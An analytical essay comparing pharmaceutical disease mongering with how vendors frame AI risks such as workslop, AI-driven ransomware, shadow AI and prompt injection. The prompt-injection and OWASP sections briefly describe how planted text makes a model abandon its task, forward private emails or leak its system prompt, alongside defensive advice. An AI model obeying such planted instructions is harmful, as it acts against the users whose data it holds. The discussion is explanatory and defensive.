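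One of the four, by Mintzes and colleagues, compared an American city with a Canadian one, where the law prohibited such advertising. In the American city, 7.2% of patients asked for an advertised drug, compared with 3.3% in the Canadian city. Doctors granted 78% and 72% of these requests, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. If the cities were otherwise alike, advertising roughly doubled the number of requests and had little effect on how often doctors granted them. Two cities provide limited evidence for that conclusion, although the researchers adjusted for several other differences.

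Becker and Midoun concluded with moderate confidence that doctors grant most of their patients' requests and that requests increase prescribing. The first conclusion looks shaky, since doctors in one of the four studies granted only a third of requests. Becker and Midoun had high confidence in none of their conclusions, and said the evidence did not settle whether the extra prescriptions were good for patients.

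The commercial effect is easier to see. The review cites estimates that each dollar of consumer advertising brings in $2.20 to $4.20 in additional drug sales. American companies spent under $800 million on this advertising in 1996 and, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), over $10 billion in 2024.

Research since then has mostly measured what people intend or believe. *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions* (2022) randomly assigned 2,874 people at risk of heart disease to groups with or without drug advertising. *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* (2026), an editorial on what the United States might learn from Switzerland's ban, accepts that advertising can make people at elevated risk more inclined to seek care and to consider well-supported treatments. But many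 people who intend to see a doctor never go. *Medical Students and Clinicians' Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* (2026) covered doctors' own views, but 85 of its 98 usable survey responses came from medical students.

Researchers have studied awareness campaigns even less. *Disease awareness campaigns in printed and online media in Latvia* (Leonardo Alves, Poplavska and colleagues, 2018) covered six months of health material from 12 newspapers and magazines and six websites. The researchers checked 157 campaign items against World Health Organization criteria and European standards, and 149 failed.

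Much of that 95% failure rate comes from how the researchers sorted the material. They classed an item as a campaign only if it listed no author, and the most common reason for failing, in 131 cases, was a missing author or source. More serious faults were less common, with 61 items containing misleading or incomplete information and 58 lacking balance. Only 13 carried a drug company's name or logo, so nobody knows how many of the rest a company had paid for. More than half (55%) mentioned something other than drugs, such as exercise or psychotherapy. That is more than the five-part pattern would predict, but news articles did so more often (71%).

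Leonardo Alves and colleagues studied the content of the campaigns, not their effects on readers. They describe the literature on those effects as relatively scarce, but cite some evidence that campaigns increase awareness, visits to doctors and prescriptions of the sponsor's product. All three would rise whether a campaign reached neglected patients or recruited healthy people.

### When a wider definition does net harm

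Telling those two outcomes apart requires knowing how ill the new patients are, and a made-up drug shows why. Suppose it halves a patient's risk of some bad event, such as a broken hip, and gives 1 patient in 100 a side effect that is equally bad. With *p* as the risk without the drug, the net gain from taking it is

0.5*p* − 0.01.

For a patient whose risk is 10%, the drug removes 5 percentage points of risk and adds 1, a net benefit of 4 points. For a patient whose risk is 1%, it removes half a point and adds 1, a net harm of half a point. The benefit and harm are equal at a risk of 2%.

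| Risk without the drug | Bad events prevented per 1,000 people | Side effects caused per 1,000 people | Net result per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 40 fewer harmed |
| 4% | 20 | 10 | 10 fewer harmed |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | no change |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 5 more harmed |

A company that persuades doctors to lower the diagnostic line from 10% to 4% widens the boundary of illness and enlarges its market, but it also helps its new customers. If the line drops below 2%, the people added between 2% and the new line are worse off on average.

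When a wider definition adds low-risk patients, a drug's overall benefit can hide the harm to them. Suppose doctors treat 1,000 people at 10% risk, and a new definition adds 4,000 people at 1%. Among the original patients, the drug prevents 50 bad events and causes 10, a net gain of 40. Among the new ones, it prevents 20 and causes 40, a net loss of 20. The company now has five times as many customers, although the drug's net benefit has halved. A trial that enrolled all 5,000 would still favour the drug, because there would be 120 bad events if everyone took it, including side effects, and 140 if no one did. The company could add 8,000 people at 1% risk, instead of 4,000, before the overall benefit fell to zero.

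Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, warn that a good average result in a trial can conceal a lack of meaningful benefit for people at lower risk. They cite earlier work that found this in trials of statins, blood thinners and some common operations. They want researchers to sort trial participants by their risk at the start, which would show the level of risk at which a treatment's benefits begin to outweigh its harms.

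The break-even point depends on how much the drug cuts risk and how often it causes harm. If the drug cut risk by a quarter instead of a half, break-even would be 4%. If it harmed 3 people in 100 instead of 1, break-even would be 6%, and a definition that looked safe at 3% would do more harm than good. So it matters a great deal whether companies report side effects fully. Cosgrove, Patterson and Bursztajn (2024), in *Industry influence on mental health research*, give an example that also involves paroxetine. The first publications from a SmithKline Beecham trial called the drug safe and effective for adolescents. When other researchers reanalysed the data, they found a previously unreported association with suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

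The arithmetic also assumes that the drug removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, which may not be true of antidepressants. Cosgrove and colleagues, firm critics of the industry, write that the average difference between drug and placebo is too small to matter to most patients except the most severely depressed, though they acknowledge a continuing debate about the details. If they are right, mildly affected people start with less risk and the drug removes a smaller fraction of it. Many of the extra prescriptions for adjustment disorder would then fall below break-even, but nobody has the figures to work out how many.

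Patients can hardly weigh a drug's benefits against its harms themselves. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that consumer advertisements rarely quantify a drug's benefit and tend to exaggerate it when they do.

### The case that too few people get treatment

Drug companies and patient groups make a serious case that undertreatment is the larger problem. Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi (2023), in *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban*, note that the industry often claims advertising improves people's knowledge of a disease and its treatment. The actors who played depressed patients and asked for nothing mostly left without a prescription, which suggests that a patient with that knowledge can be better off.

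The dispute has mainly centred on osteoporosis, the thinning of bones that makes them break easily. *Selling sickness*, the 2002 BMJ article, used it as an example of a risk factor that companies promote as a disease. Letters to the journal that year objected that many people with osteoporosis were getting no treatment. *Inappropriate prescribing for osteoporosis*, a letter in the Medical Journal of Australia answering critics who had written in 2009, made a similar complaint, calling the condition "underdiagnosed, underinvestigated and undertreated". In Britain, New Statesman (2015) reported that only 25% of people who had suffered a fragility fracture, a break that a minor fall can cause in weak bone, had their bone health assessed afterwards.

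These failures are real and, by the net-harm test, seriously harmful, because someone who has already broken a bone in a minor fall is at high risk of breaking another, which treatment could help prevent. Some British hospitals responded by setting up a service, rather than a publicity campaign, that refers fracture patients for bone scans and follows them up. It raised the assessment rate to nearly 100% and, according to the magazine, more than paid for itself, but only about a third of England's acute hospital trusts had one. An awareness campaign is much less targeted. One of the Latvian items told readers that osteoporosis breaks someone's bone every 30 seconds, a figure that might send a woman with a broken wrist to her doctor but is just as likely to alarm a healthy woman of 50.

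The Australian letter recommends choosing patients by their absolute risk, meaning their actual chance of a fracture, and so do Moynihan, Henry and Moons. The two sides disagree about how many untreated people are above the break-even line.

Medicine can overtreat some patients while undertreating others. *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* collects estimates that about 10% of care is harmful and another 30% is of little value. Meanwhile, patients with heart failure and chronic lung disease go without beta-blockers that would help them. The two problems can make each other worse, because time and money spent on people who don't need care are unavailable to people who do. Patient groups with professional advocates can also win attention at the expense of groups that have none. Drug company money may worsen that imbalance, since a company has little reason to publicise a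 disease it sells no treatment for.

Undertreatment is also easier to notice than overtreatment. A patient whose doctor missed a disease may complain or sue, but people treated for a harmless condition often believe that the treatment saved them. The paper calls this the popularity paradox.

After the Paxil experiment, Kravitz argued for regulating drug advertising and using its power for the public good, rather than banning it, in *What Are the Public Health Effects of Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising?* (2006), a published debate. Another contribution to the debate was the argument that advertisements may raise patients' expectations and so strengthen the treatment's placebo effect. If so, patients would get some real benefit even where the drug's chemistry contributed little, though they would still risk its side effects.

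### What nobody has measured

No study appears to have measured how many people diagnosed as a result of a drug company's awareness campaign were helped by treatment and how many were harmed. Researchers have separately studied what campaigns contain, how often patients ask for drugs, and how doctors respond to those requests.

To judge whether a campaign harmed or helped patients, researchers would need more than prescription counts. They would need to know how ill the new patients were before treatment and follow them long enough to see both benefits and side effects. They would also need a comparison group that the campaign had not reached, since they could not identify individual patients who were overdiagnosed.

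The calculations of harm and benefit also leave out the effect of the diagnosis itself. Someone who sees a campaign, gets a diagnosis and declines the drug may still worry for years, or may be relieved to have a name for the problem. No one seems to have compared a company's campaign with a public one on the same budget, which would show how much of the benefit depends on a seller's involvement.

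Such research is feasible. Becker and Midoun suggest, among other designs, interrupted time series, in which researchers track a trend long enough before and after a change to see whether the change shifted it. To study an awareness campaign this way, researchers would need its start date, the places where it ran, and medical records detailed enough to separate mild cases from severe ones.

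## Which companies have named an AI problem and sold a remedy for it?

The coaching company BetterUp and the cybersecurity company Safe Security have each helped publish an alarming figure about an AI problem that their own products address. IBM has done much the same with "shadow AI", a term it did not invent. All three problems exist, but the evidence for the figures is much weaker than the evidence for the problems. By contrast, the programmer who named prompt injection had no product to sell as a remedy for it.

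### Workslop

In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" in Harvard Business Review. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, an infographic for employers, defines it as "AI-generated work content that masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. A typical example is a long, tidy report that a colleague has to rewrite. People were sending each other padded reports long before chatbots existed.

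The figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. Of these, 40% reported receiving workslop in the last month, and each incident took them an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, then scaled it up to a firm of 10,000 people:

10,000 × 0.40 = 4,000 affected employees

4,000 × $186 × 12 = $8,928,000 a year

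BetterUp rounds this to $9 million. Hardly any of the inputs are independent measurements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff affected | 40% | What workers believed they had received |
| Time lost per incident | 1 hour 56 minutes | Workers' own estimates |
| Monthly cost per affected employee | $186 | Workers' time estimates and the salaries they reported |
| Months | 12 | An assumption that every month resembles the one in the survey |
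| Size of firm | 10,000 | An example BetterUp chose |

The wording of the survey made overcounting easy. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, quotes the main question, which covered work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that looked complete but was unhelpful, poor or apparently low in effort. The question also listed signs that such work might show, such as being "overly long, hard to read, fancy", or different in tone from usual. A respondent annoyed by a colleague's memo therefore had to guess whether AI had written it, using signs that would also fit many memos written without AI.

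The $186 is also hard to reconstruct. If it covered a single incident of 1 hour 56 minutes, the worker would earn about $96 an hour, or roughly $200,000 a year. Most desk workers earn much less, so the figure presumably covers more than one incident a month, but the infographic does not give the number of incidents. Collins reads the two hours as a monthly total, which would make the $186 look too high.

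A bigger problem with the $9 million estimate is that someone would have had to do the work anyway. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, which gives slightly different survey figures (1,004 respondents and 1 hour 51 minutes), reports that dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the job properly. If so, only 20 of the 111 minutes are extra time, and scaling the $9 million down in proportion gives about $1.6 million. Counting the sender's time on the bad version would raise that somewhat, but the sender would have to have spent a great deal of time on it to bring the total back to $9 million.

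BetterUp nevertheless calls its estimate "a floor, not a ceiling", because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. Collins argues that it also leaves out the bad work the same people would have sent without AI and the time that good AI-assisted work saves, both of which would lower the estimate. A survey limited to bad experiences cannot show whether AI is a net cost to a firm.

BetterUp then uses the figures to promote its product. Its infographic reports 61% less workslop where teams trust each other, and says employees who feel confident and in control of AI tools are half as likely to send it. "Neither comes from a better AI tool," BetterUp adds, and shortly afterwards, "That's what BetterUp is built for." But the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show that trust prevents workslop. Workslop could instead reduce trust. In the same infographic, 42% of recipients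 said they trusted the sender less afterwards.

The campaign had allied experts and much free publicity. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* repeats the main figures, advertises the company's "Human Transformation Platform" and invites visitors to contribute workslop stories to further research. Some journalists misreported the findings. MacLellan's Fortune article, *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, 'workslop' is a giant time suck* (2025), described the 1,150 workers surveyed as workers at 1,150 companies, and suggested an "anti-workslop workshop" with advice from the head of an AI consultancy. UNLEASH's headline, *40% of AI-generated content is 'workslop'* (2025), presents a share of workers as a share of everything AI produces, which the survey didn't measure.

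The press did better on disclosure than newspapers had with restless legs syndrome. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) identified BetterUp as a leadership coaching platform, and RNZ's *What is workslop?* identified Kate Niederhoffer, one of the study's authors, as a vice president of BetterUp Labs. Readers who knew what BetterUp sold could at least take its commercial interest into account.

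In its article, BetterUp also advises managers to set clear rules for using AI, give feedback and share context, all of which they can do without hiring a coach.

Other researchers have since heard the same complaint from workers. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) said that AI had moved work to the people who receive it instead of removing it. One hated getting documents with a note asking the recipient to check the AI's facts, which they considered the sender's job. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of software developers' discussions, records a similar complaint that AI lets people produce code quickly while reviewers lose time checking it.

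Researchers have also begun to use BetterUp's word "workslop". *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (November 2026) uses it as an ordinary research term, but adds that few studies have directly compared how work done with and without AI affects relations between colleagues. There is therefore good evidence for the annoyance but not for the $9 million figure, and nobody seems to have checked whether people who use AI send more bad work than they did before.

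### The ransomware paper

BetterUp's figures at least measured what workers thought, but the ransomware researchers counted attacks without establishing whether AI was involved.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Michael Siegel, Sander Zeijlemaker and two co-authors wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Siegel and Zeijlemaker worked with the cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan business school. Their co-authors worked for Safe Security, which one of them, Vidit Baxi, co-founded.

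The body of the working paper contains a narrower claim, that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded events, or 80.83%, came from "threat actors utilizing AI". Siegel and colleagues reached the 2,272 by labelling eight criminal groups as users of AI and adding up all their attacks: 815 by LockBit, 548 by RansomHub, 314 by Akira and 595 by the other five groups. The paper does not show that AI played a part in each of these attacks.

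The total of 2,811 is also odd, because it equals the sum of the 2024 column in a later table of yearly attacks by ten "AI associated" ransomware groups. So the 80% appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups that the authors had picked for their links to AI, not their share of all ransomware attacks. The other two groups, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. If the table's heading is right and all ten groups used AI, the same method would give 100%.

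Some of the sources do not support the labels. In two places, the authors treat an association with AI as evidence of its use. For Akira, they cite a web page whose title warns that the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the 314 attacks they count are from 2024. They also write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022. Their source is a press release from SlashNext, an email security company, and the figure in the headline is a 1,265% rise in phishing emails of all kinds since the launch of ChatGPT.

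The evidence of AI use is strongest for FunkSec. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* accepts that the group probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. FunkSec's 74 attacks are 2.6% of the 2,811. This shows how much the 80% figure depends on the labels, though 2.6% is not an estimate of the true share, since other groups may have used AI without being detected.

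Safe Security sells some of the remedies in the paper. Siegel and colleagues recommend "automated AI driven risk quantification", which is software that estimates how much danger a firm's weaknesses put it in. Their footnote links to a Safe Security blog post about how the company is transforming cyber risk management. They also recommend human oversight, sharing intelligence about attacks, patching software and replacing stolen passwords. Much of this would be sensible even if attackers didn't use AI.

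The figure circulated for a few months with little challenge. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) told readers of a security trade site that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The research group, MIT CAMS, also promoted the paper in a conference summary that links to it and pictures Siegel and Baxi on a panel together.

Security researchers who track these groups then criticized the paper's method. In TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont calls the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and says that it describes almost every major ransomware group, without evidence, as using AI. He also objected to the inclusion of Emotet, malware that he said had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the methodology. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that the error came from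 assuming that any group known to use AI for anything was also using it to make malware, whereas the leading groups have skilled programmers of their own.

MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was being updated after recent reviews. According to TechRadar, Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. This position is reasonable, but it differs from the paper's claim that AI drove 80% of attacks. Researchers could not have known that figure if they still need a way to measure AI's role.

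The critics also raised an industry tie. Techzine reported a possible conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The company's website partly supports this. Its *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Siegel as a member, but a technical advisory board is not a board of directors, and the undated page does not establish that Siegel was a member in April 2025. The paper gives only MIT affiliations for Siegel, but its title page identifies two authors as Safe Security employees, so readers could see that a seller had helped to write it.

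MIT Sloan had publicised the paper in an article on its website. After the withdrawal, it removed the number and other references to the paper from the article but kept the advice. The revised article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, carries an editor's note about the deletions and still recommends three types of defence, including automated risk analysis. MIT CAMS's *Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the group's work in the last quarter of that year, mentions neither the withdrawal nor a new version. As of December 2026, no revised paper appears to have come out.

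Unit 42, the research team of competing security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much lower figure in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, including some that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 turned up on customers' machines, and seven of those were versions of FunkSec. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. The company's existing products caught all 12 by the same methods that catch conventional malware.

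Unit 42 looked for AI in the malware, which is a different measure from the MIT paper's. It would miss a criminal who used a chatbot to write a convincing email and then sent ordinary ransomware. The data from customers' machines end in June 2025, over a year before publication, so they are a fair comparison for the MIT paper but a poor guide to attacks in 2026. Palo Alto Networks also has its own interest in reporting that its products already work. Still, the finding weakens the case for treating AI-driven ransomware as a separate condition, at least in that period, because the same defences worked whether or not AI had helped to write the code.

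### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved, such as pasting a client's contract into an unapproved chatbot. The term adapts "shadow IT", an older name for any software or device that staff use without permission. IBM therefore did not name the problem, but it did estimate how much it costs.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* estimates the cost of shadow AI. IBM sponsors and publishes the annual study, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data. Of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition, all of which had suffered a data breach, one in five said they had had a breach due to shadow AI. The average breach cost $4.44 million overall, and breaches at organisations with a lot of shadow AI cost $670,000 more on average than those at organisations with little or none. Attackers also obtained customers' personal information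 more often in incidents involving shadow AI.

Every organisation in the sample had already had a breach, so the one-in-five figure cannot show how likely shadow AI is to cause one. Hypothetically, if 5% of all firms had a breach in a given year and one in five of those breaches involved shadow AI, 1% of all firms would have had a breach involving shadow AI.

The $670,000 figure has a different weakness, because it compares two groups of firms that probably differ in other ways. A firm that has lost track of its staff's chatbots may also be careless about passwords and old accounts. Some of the extra cost could come from that carelessness, and buying software to find the chatbots would not remove that part.

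Even if shadow AI caused the whole difference, the net-harm test would still have to include the chance of a breach. At the same made-up rate of 5% a year, the expected extra cost to a firm with heavy shadow AI would be 0.05 × $670,000, or $33,500 a year. Software that cost more than this would lose the firm money, unless shadow AI also made breaches more likely. It may well do so, but a sample of only breached firms can't show whether it does. The calculation also leaves out what staff gain from the tools, and they presumably gain something, since they break the rules to use them.

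IBM sells watsonx.governance, which helps firms keep track of their AI systems and the rules that apply to them, and Guardium AI Security, which looks for AI systems that the security team does not know about. In June 2025 IBM announced that it was linking the two more closely. IBM's breach report came out at the end of July and recommended that firms connect their AI security with their AI governance.

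The advice closely matches IBM's products, but this is weak evidence of disease mongering. The study had run for two decades and covered many other causes of expensive breaches, so IBM did not set it up to sell AI governance. It also reported that 63% of the organisations had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. That suggests a cheap remedy, since a firm can write a policy without buying anything from IBM. It can also give staff an approved tool good enough that they stop looking for others.

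### Prompt injection

Simon Willison, an independent programmer, named prompt injection in a blog post in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a data scientist, had just shown that a model told to translate a piece of text would abandon the task if the text contained instructions to do something else. Willison compared this to SQL injection, a long-established attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. In both cases the program mixes its owner's instructions with a stranger's text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

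Within days of coining the term, Willison admitted in a second post to not knowing how to solve the problem, and argued in a third against using more AI to detect the attacks. This is roughly the opposite of condition branding, since the person who named the problem was warning people against the most obvious product.

But Preamble, a company that sells AI safety products, may have found the weakness first. It says it discovered the attack in May 2022, called it "command injection" and reported it privately to OpenAI. If Willison had never written about it, the accepted name might have come from a vendor, but the weakness and the danger to users of vulnerable systems would have been the same.

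Commercial products soon followed. Lakera, a Swiss start-up, launched a filter for prompt injection attacks in 2023. The same year, the security non-profit OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models. The problem was named without a commercial motive, but this does not show that any product sold later works.

The term "prompt injection" has also broadened, and many people now use it to include jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Willison objected to this in 2024 because the two have different victims. Jailbreaking may embarrass the developer or help someone misuse the model, while prompt injection can make a person's own AI assistant act against them, for example by forwarding their private emails. A vendor that counts both together can report more attacks, but the looser usage seems to have spread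 mainly through confusion, since "prompt injection" sounds like it means putting any bad prompt into a model.

In 2025 Willison also publicised an alternative to detection tools, advising people not to give an AI system access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out all at the same time. Removing any one of these blocks the theft of data even if the model follows a planted instruction. The restriction makes assistants less convenient, since one that can read incoming email and send replies is more useful than one that can only read. People can follow the advice without knowing how common the attacks are, and nobody earns a fee from it.

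### The four cases compared

The table below compares what each company or person published about the problem with the five-part pattern. For prompt injection, it covers Willison, not the companies that later sold filters. "Partly" means the evidence is mixed.

| Case | New name or wider boundary | Seller-backed figures | Campaign with allied experts | Product for sale | Silence about alternatives and costs |
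|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workslop (BetterUp) | Yes, a new name | Yes, built on workers' estimates | Yes, with Stanford researchers | Yes, a coaching platform | Partly: lists free steps but leaves out the time AI saves |
| AI-driven ransomware (Safe Security) | Yes, all attacks by groups labelled as AI users | Yes, since withdrawn | Yes, with MIT Sloan researchers | Yes, risk-management software | Partly: recommends basic security, but mostly in automated form |
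| Shadow AI (IBM) | No, adapted from an older term | Yes, from breached firms only | Partly: an outside firm collects the data | Yes, governance and security software | Partly: draws attention to missing policies but leaves out what staff gain |
| Prompt injection (Willison) | Yes, a new name | No | No | No | No, publicises a free alternative and admits its cost |

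## Who decides what counts as a disease or as an AI failure?

A company can coin a name like "workslop" by itself, but it needs other people to agree before a condition enters a diagnostic manual or a risk joins the checklist that corporate buyers use. In medicine, expert panels decide, and most of their members have industry ties. In AI security, the best-known list comes from OWASP, a non-profit whose volunteers vote on what to include and whose sponsors sell protection against the listed risks. The main study of the medical panels could not establish whether industry money had changed any definition, and nobody seems to have studied the question for OWASP.

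### How medical panels widen a definition

Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, checked how American panels had changed the definitions of common conditions. They built a list of conditions from the costliest diseases and best-selling drugs in the United States, then looked for the most recent panel publication on each between 2000 and April 2013. They found 16 publications from 15 panels, covering 14 conditions.

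All six researchers judged whether each proposal would tend to increase the number of people with the diagnosis. Ten would, one would reduce it, and for five the effect was unclear. The ten widened a definition in one of three ways:

| Way of widening | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a "pre-disease" | High blood pressure, Alzheimer's disease | A 2003 panel introduced "pre-hypertension" for people whose blood pressure had counted as normal |
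| Lowering the threshold | High cholesterol (2002), attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression, acid reflux | A psychiatric panel removed the exception for bereavement, so a grieving person could qualify as depressed |
| Diagnosing earlier or by a different method | Rheumatoid arthritis, multiple sclerosis, heart attack, high cholesterol (2012) | A single scan could be enough to diagnose multiple sclerosis |

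Some of these changes had respectable reasons. The blood pressure panel cited studies that linked later illness to levels then considered normal, and the arthritis panel wanted researchers to use the same criteria.

Six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms, all briefly, and none assessed them rigorously. The ADHD panel acknowledged that more people would get the diagnosis but expected the increase to be "negligible". The heart attack panel noted that the label might affect patients' state of mind, life insurance and careers, but did not go further. In 1999, Schwartz and Woloshin had estimated that new definitions of four conditions would together label three-quarters of American adults as diseased. They had called the harm to those people an open question, and Moynihan and colleagues found that it was still largely open.

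In the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had industry ties, and people with ties led 12 of the panels. The typical member with ties had links to seven companies. Those companies usually had a commercial interest in the condition under review. Three makers of blood pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 people who created the pre-hypertension category, and GlaxoSmithKline, which sold leading asthma drugs, had paid 20 of the 24 members of a 2009 asthma panel as advisers or speakers.

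### Why the ties cannot explain the changes

Moynihan and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude from these two findings that the companies bought wider definitions. Nearly every panel was full of people with industry ties, so the study had no comparison group to show what panels without such people would have decided.

The only panel that narrowed a definition, that of anaemia in chronic kidney disease, complicates the conclusion that industry ties lead panels to widen definitions. Fifteen of its 17 members had ties, 13 of them to Amgen, which sold a drug for the condition and presumably had nothing to gain from a smaller pool of patients.

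The study's figures show no obvious link between ties and widening either. In the eight cases of widening for which it gives a percentage, an average of 72% of members had ties. In the six cases where the definition narrowed or the effect was unclear, the average was 73%. (The mood disorders panel is in both groups, because it widened depression and made an unclear change to bipolar disorder.) Leaving out the diabetes panel, whose members reported no ties, would raise the second average to 88%. Averages that can shift this much when one panel is removed can't settle whether there is a link.

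Other factors could explain the widening. Better tests find disease earlier, and specialists see the patients who were diagnosed too late. Companies may also choose advisers who already believe that doctors are missing cases. However, the study counted only the ties that members disclosed, so the real number was probably higher. Because it chose conditions partly by drug sales, the 75% may not hold for conditions where companies have less to gain.

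It seems that most panel members had a reason to favor one outcome, and that the panels skipped the assessment that would have shown whether this mattered. Skipping it was a procedural failure, whatever anyone's motives were.

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, had already recommended in 2009 that groups writing clinical guidelines generally exclude people with conflicts of interest. Its 2011 rules said that members should have no conflicts whenever possible, that those with conflicts should be a minority, and that the chair should have none. Moynihan and colleagues found little sign of change. The average share of members with ties was 76% on panels that published in 2012 and 74% on earlier ones. However, many of the 2012 panels had presumably chosen their members before the 2011 rules came out, so they were an early test.

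### Alzheimer's disease without symptoms

Alzheimer's disease shows how a research category can turn into a diagnosis. In 2011, a panel from the National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association defined "preclinical" Alzheimer's, for people who have biological signs of the disease, such as a build-up of amyloid protein in the brain, but no symptoms. The panel cited new evidence about these signs, called biomarkers, and restricted the category to research. Its only comment on possible harms was that the "ethical and practical implications" of such a diagnosis needed study. Twenty-six of the panel's 46 members had industry ties, including 14 with ties to Eli Lilly, which was developing a drug against amyloid.

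In 2024, a workgroup convened by the Alzheimer's Association went further and wrote criteria for use in clinics. Under these criteria, an abnormal result on certain biomarker tests is enough to establish the disease, and a person with no symptoms can be at stage 1. The workgroup reasoned that the disease starts in the brain years before memory fails, so symptoms result from it and shouldn't define it. It argued that doctors diagnose other diseases before patients feel ill and should be able to do the same for Alzheimer's. It also advised against testing people without symptoms in ordinary care, because no approved treatment existed for them. Several members of the workgroup were drug company employees.

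Reddy (2025), one of the critics, accepts in *Redefining disease in the age of blood-based biomarkers* that new blood tests help to diagnose people with memory problems, but objects to diagnosing people who have no such problems. Two drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, had recently come on the market, and a diagnosis based on biomarkers alone could add a very large group of customers before there was good evidence that the drugs would help them.

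Reddy's account of how this came about is less convincing. The push to revise the criteria followed the drugs' approval, which Reddy calls "no coincidence", but the 2011 panel had proposed the symptomless category more than a decade before either drug was approved. Reddy also describes earlier definitions as the work of impartial physicians and researchers, but nine of the 11 people who wrote the 2003 blood pressure definition had industry ties.

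In 2024, an international working group of dementia researchers made a stronger objection that doesn't depend on motive. Many people with abnormal biomarkers never develop dementia, so the group preferred to call them "at risk". If the group is right, the wider definition inherently leads to overdiagnosis.

Both sides accept that abnormal biomarkers raise the chance of dementia, but they disagree about whether to call a raised chance a disease. A healthy 60-year-old will take "you have Alzheimer's" very differently from "your risk is above average". The label may also determine who gets the drugs if regulators ever approve them for people without symptoms. Trials in such people could show whether early diagnosis does more good than harm, which a definition cannot, but they were still running when the workgroup published.

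### How a risk gets onto the OWASP list

The closest thing AI security has to a diagnostic manual is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks in software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers use it to decide what to fix first. OWASP has published three editions, in 2023, in November 2024 (dated 2025) and in August 2026.

Volunteers write the OWASP list. For the 2025 edition, people could submit new candidates between 15 May and 15 June 2024. The project then gave each candidate a lead volunteer, who developed the entry with comments from a Slack channel, according to OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024). The four emerging candidates included "system prompt leakage", in which a user gets an AI system to reveal the hidden instructions its developer gave it. It made the final list, but "backdoor attacks" and "insecure design"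 did not get entries of their own.

OWASP (2024) described the rest of the process as brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. It said it added system prompt leakage because there were real cases and the community had "highly requested" it. Those are sensible reasons to investigate a risk, but they don't measure how common or damaging it is.

The ranking vote is separate from votes on how the project is run. According to OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone may make a proposal, which can go ahead if nobody objects within 72 hours. On strategic or legal matters, everyone may give an opinion, but only the board, the core team and the leaders of particular initiatives have binding votes.

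Hundreds of practitioners took part in the ranking, whereas the medical panels averaged 21 members. A single company could not easily swing a vote among hundreds of people. But a large number of voters gives less protection against an interest that most of them share, and people who work in AI security, whether or not they sell it, benefit when employers take it seriously.

### Who pays for the list, and who has to disclose it

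OWASP began selling sponsorship of the project in November 2024, when it announced the 2025 edition. The first eleven sponsors included Palo Alto Networks and Lakera, which makes prompt injection filters. OWASP added nine more in April 2025, including Trend Micro and ByteDance (OWASP, 2025), and others have joined since. Most of the sponsors sell security products.

Sponsors pay OWASP modest sums. OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* [sic] lists annual prices from $7,500 for a small start-up at the Silver level to $35,000 for a large company at Gold. If all eleven original sponsors had paid the top price, the project would have received $385,000 a year. In return, according to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, companies get their logo in everything the project produces, joint webinars, and badges for their own websites. OWASP says there that sponsorship "does not impact project governance, which remains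 open and unbiased".

The dates partly support OWASP. Prompt injection already ranked first in the 2023 edition, before anyone could buy a sponsorship. But companies also contribute staff time, and they were doing so before sponsorships were available. Prompt Security, another of the original sponsors, said it had supported the project "from the start".

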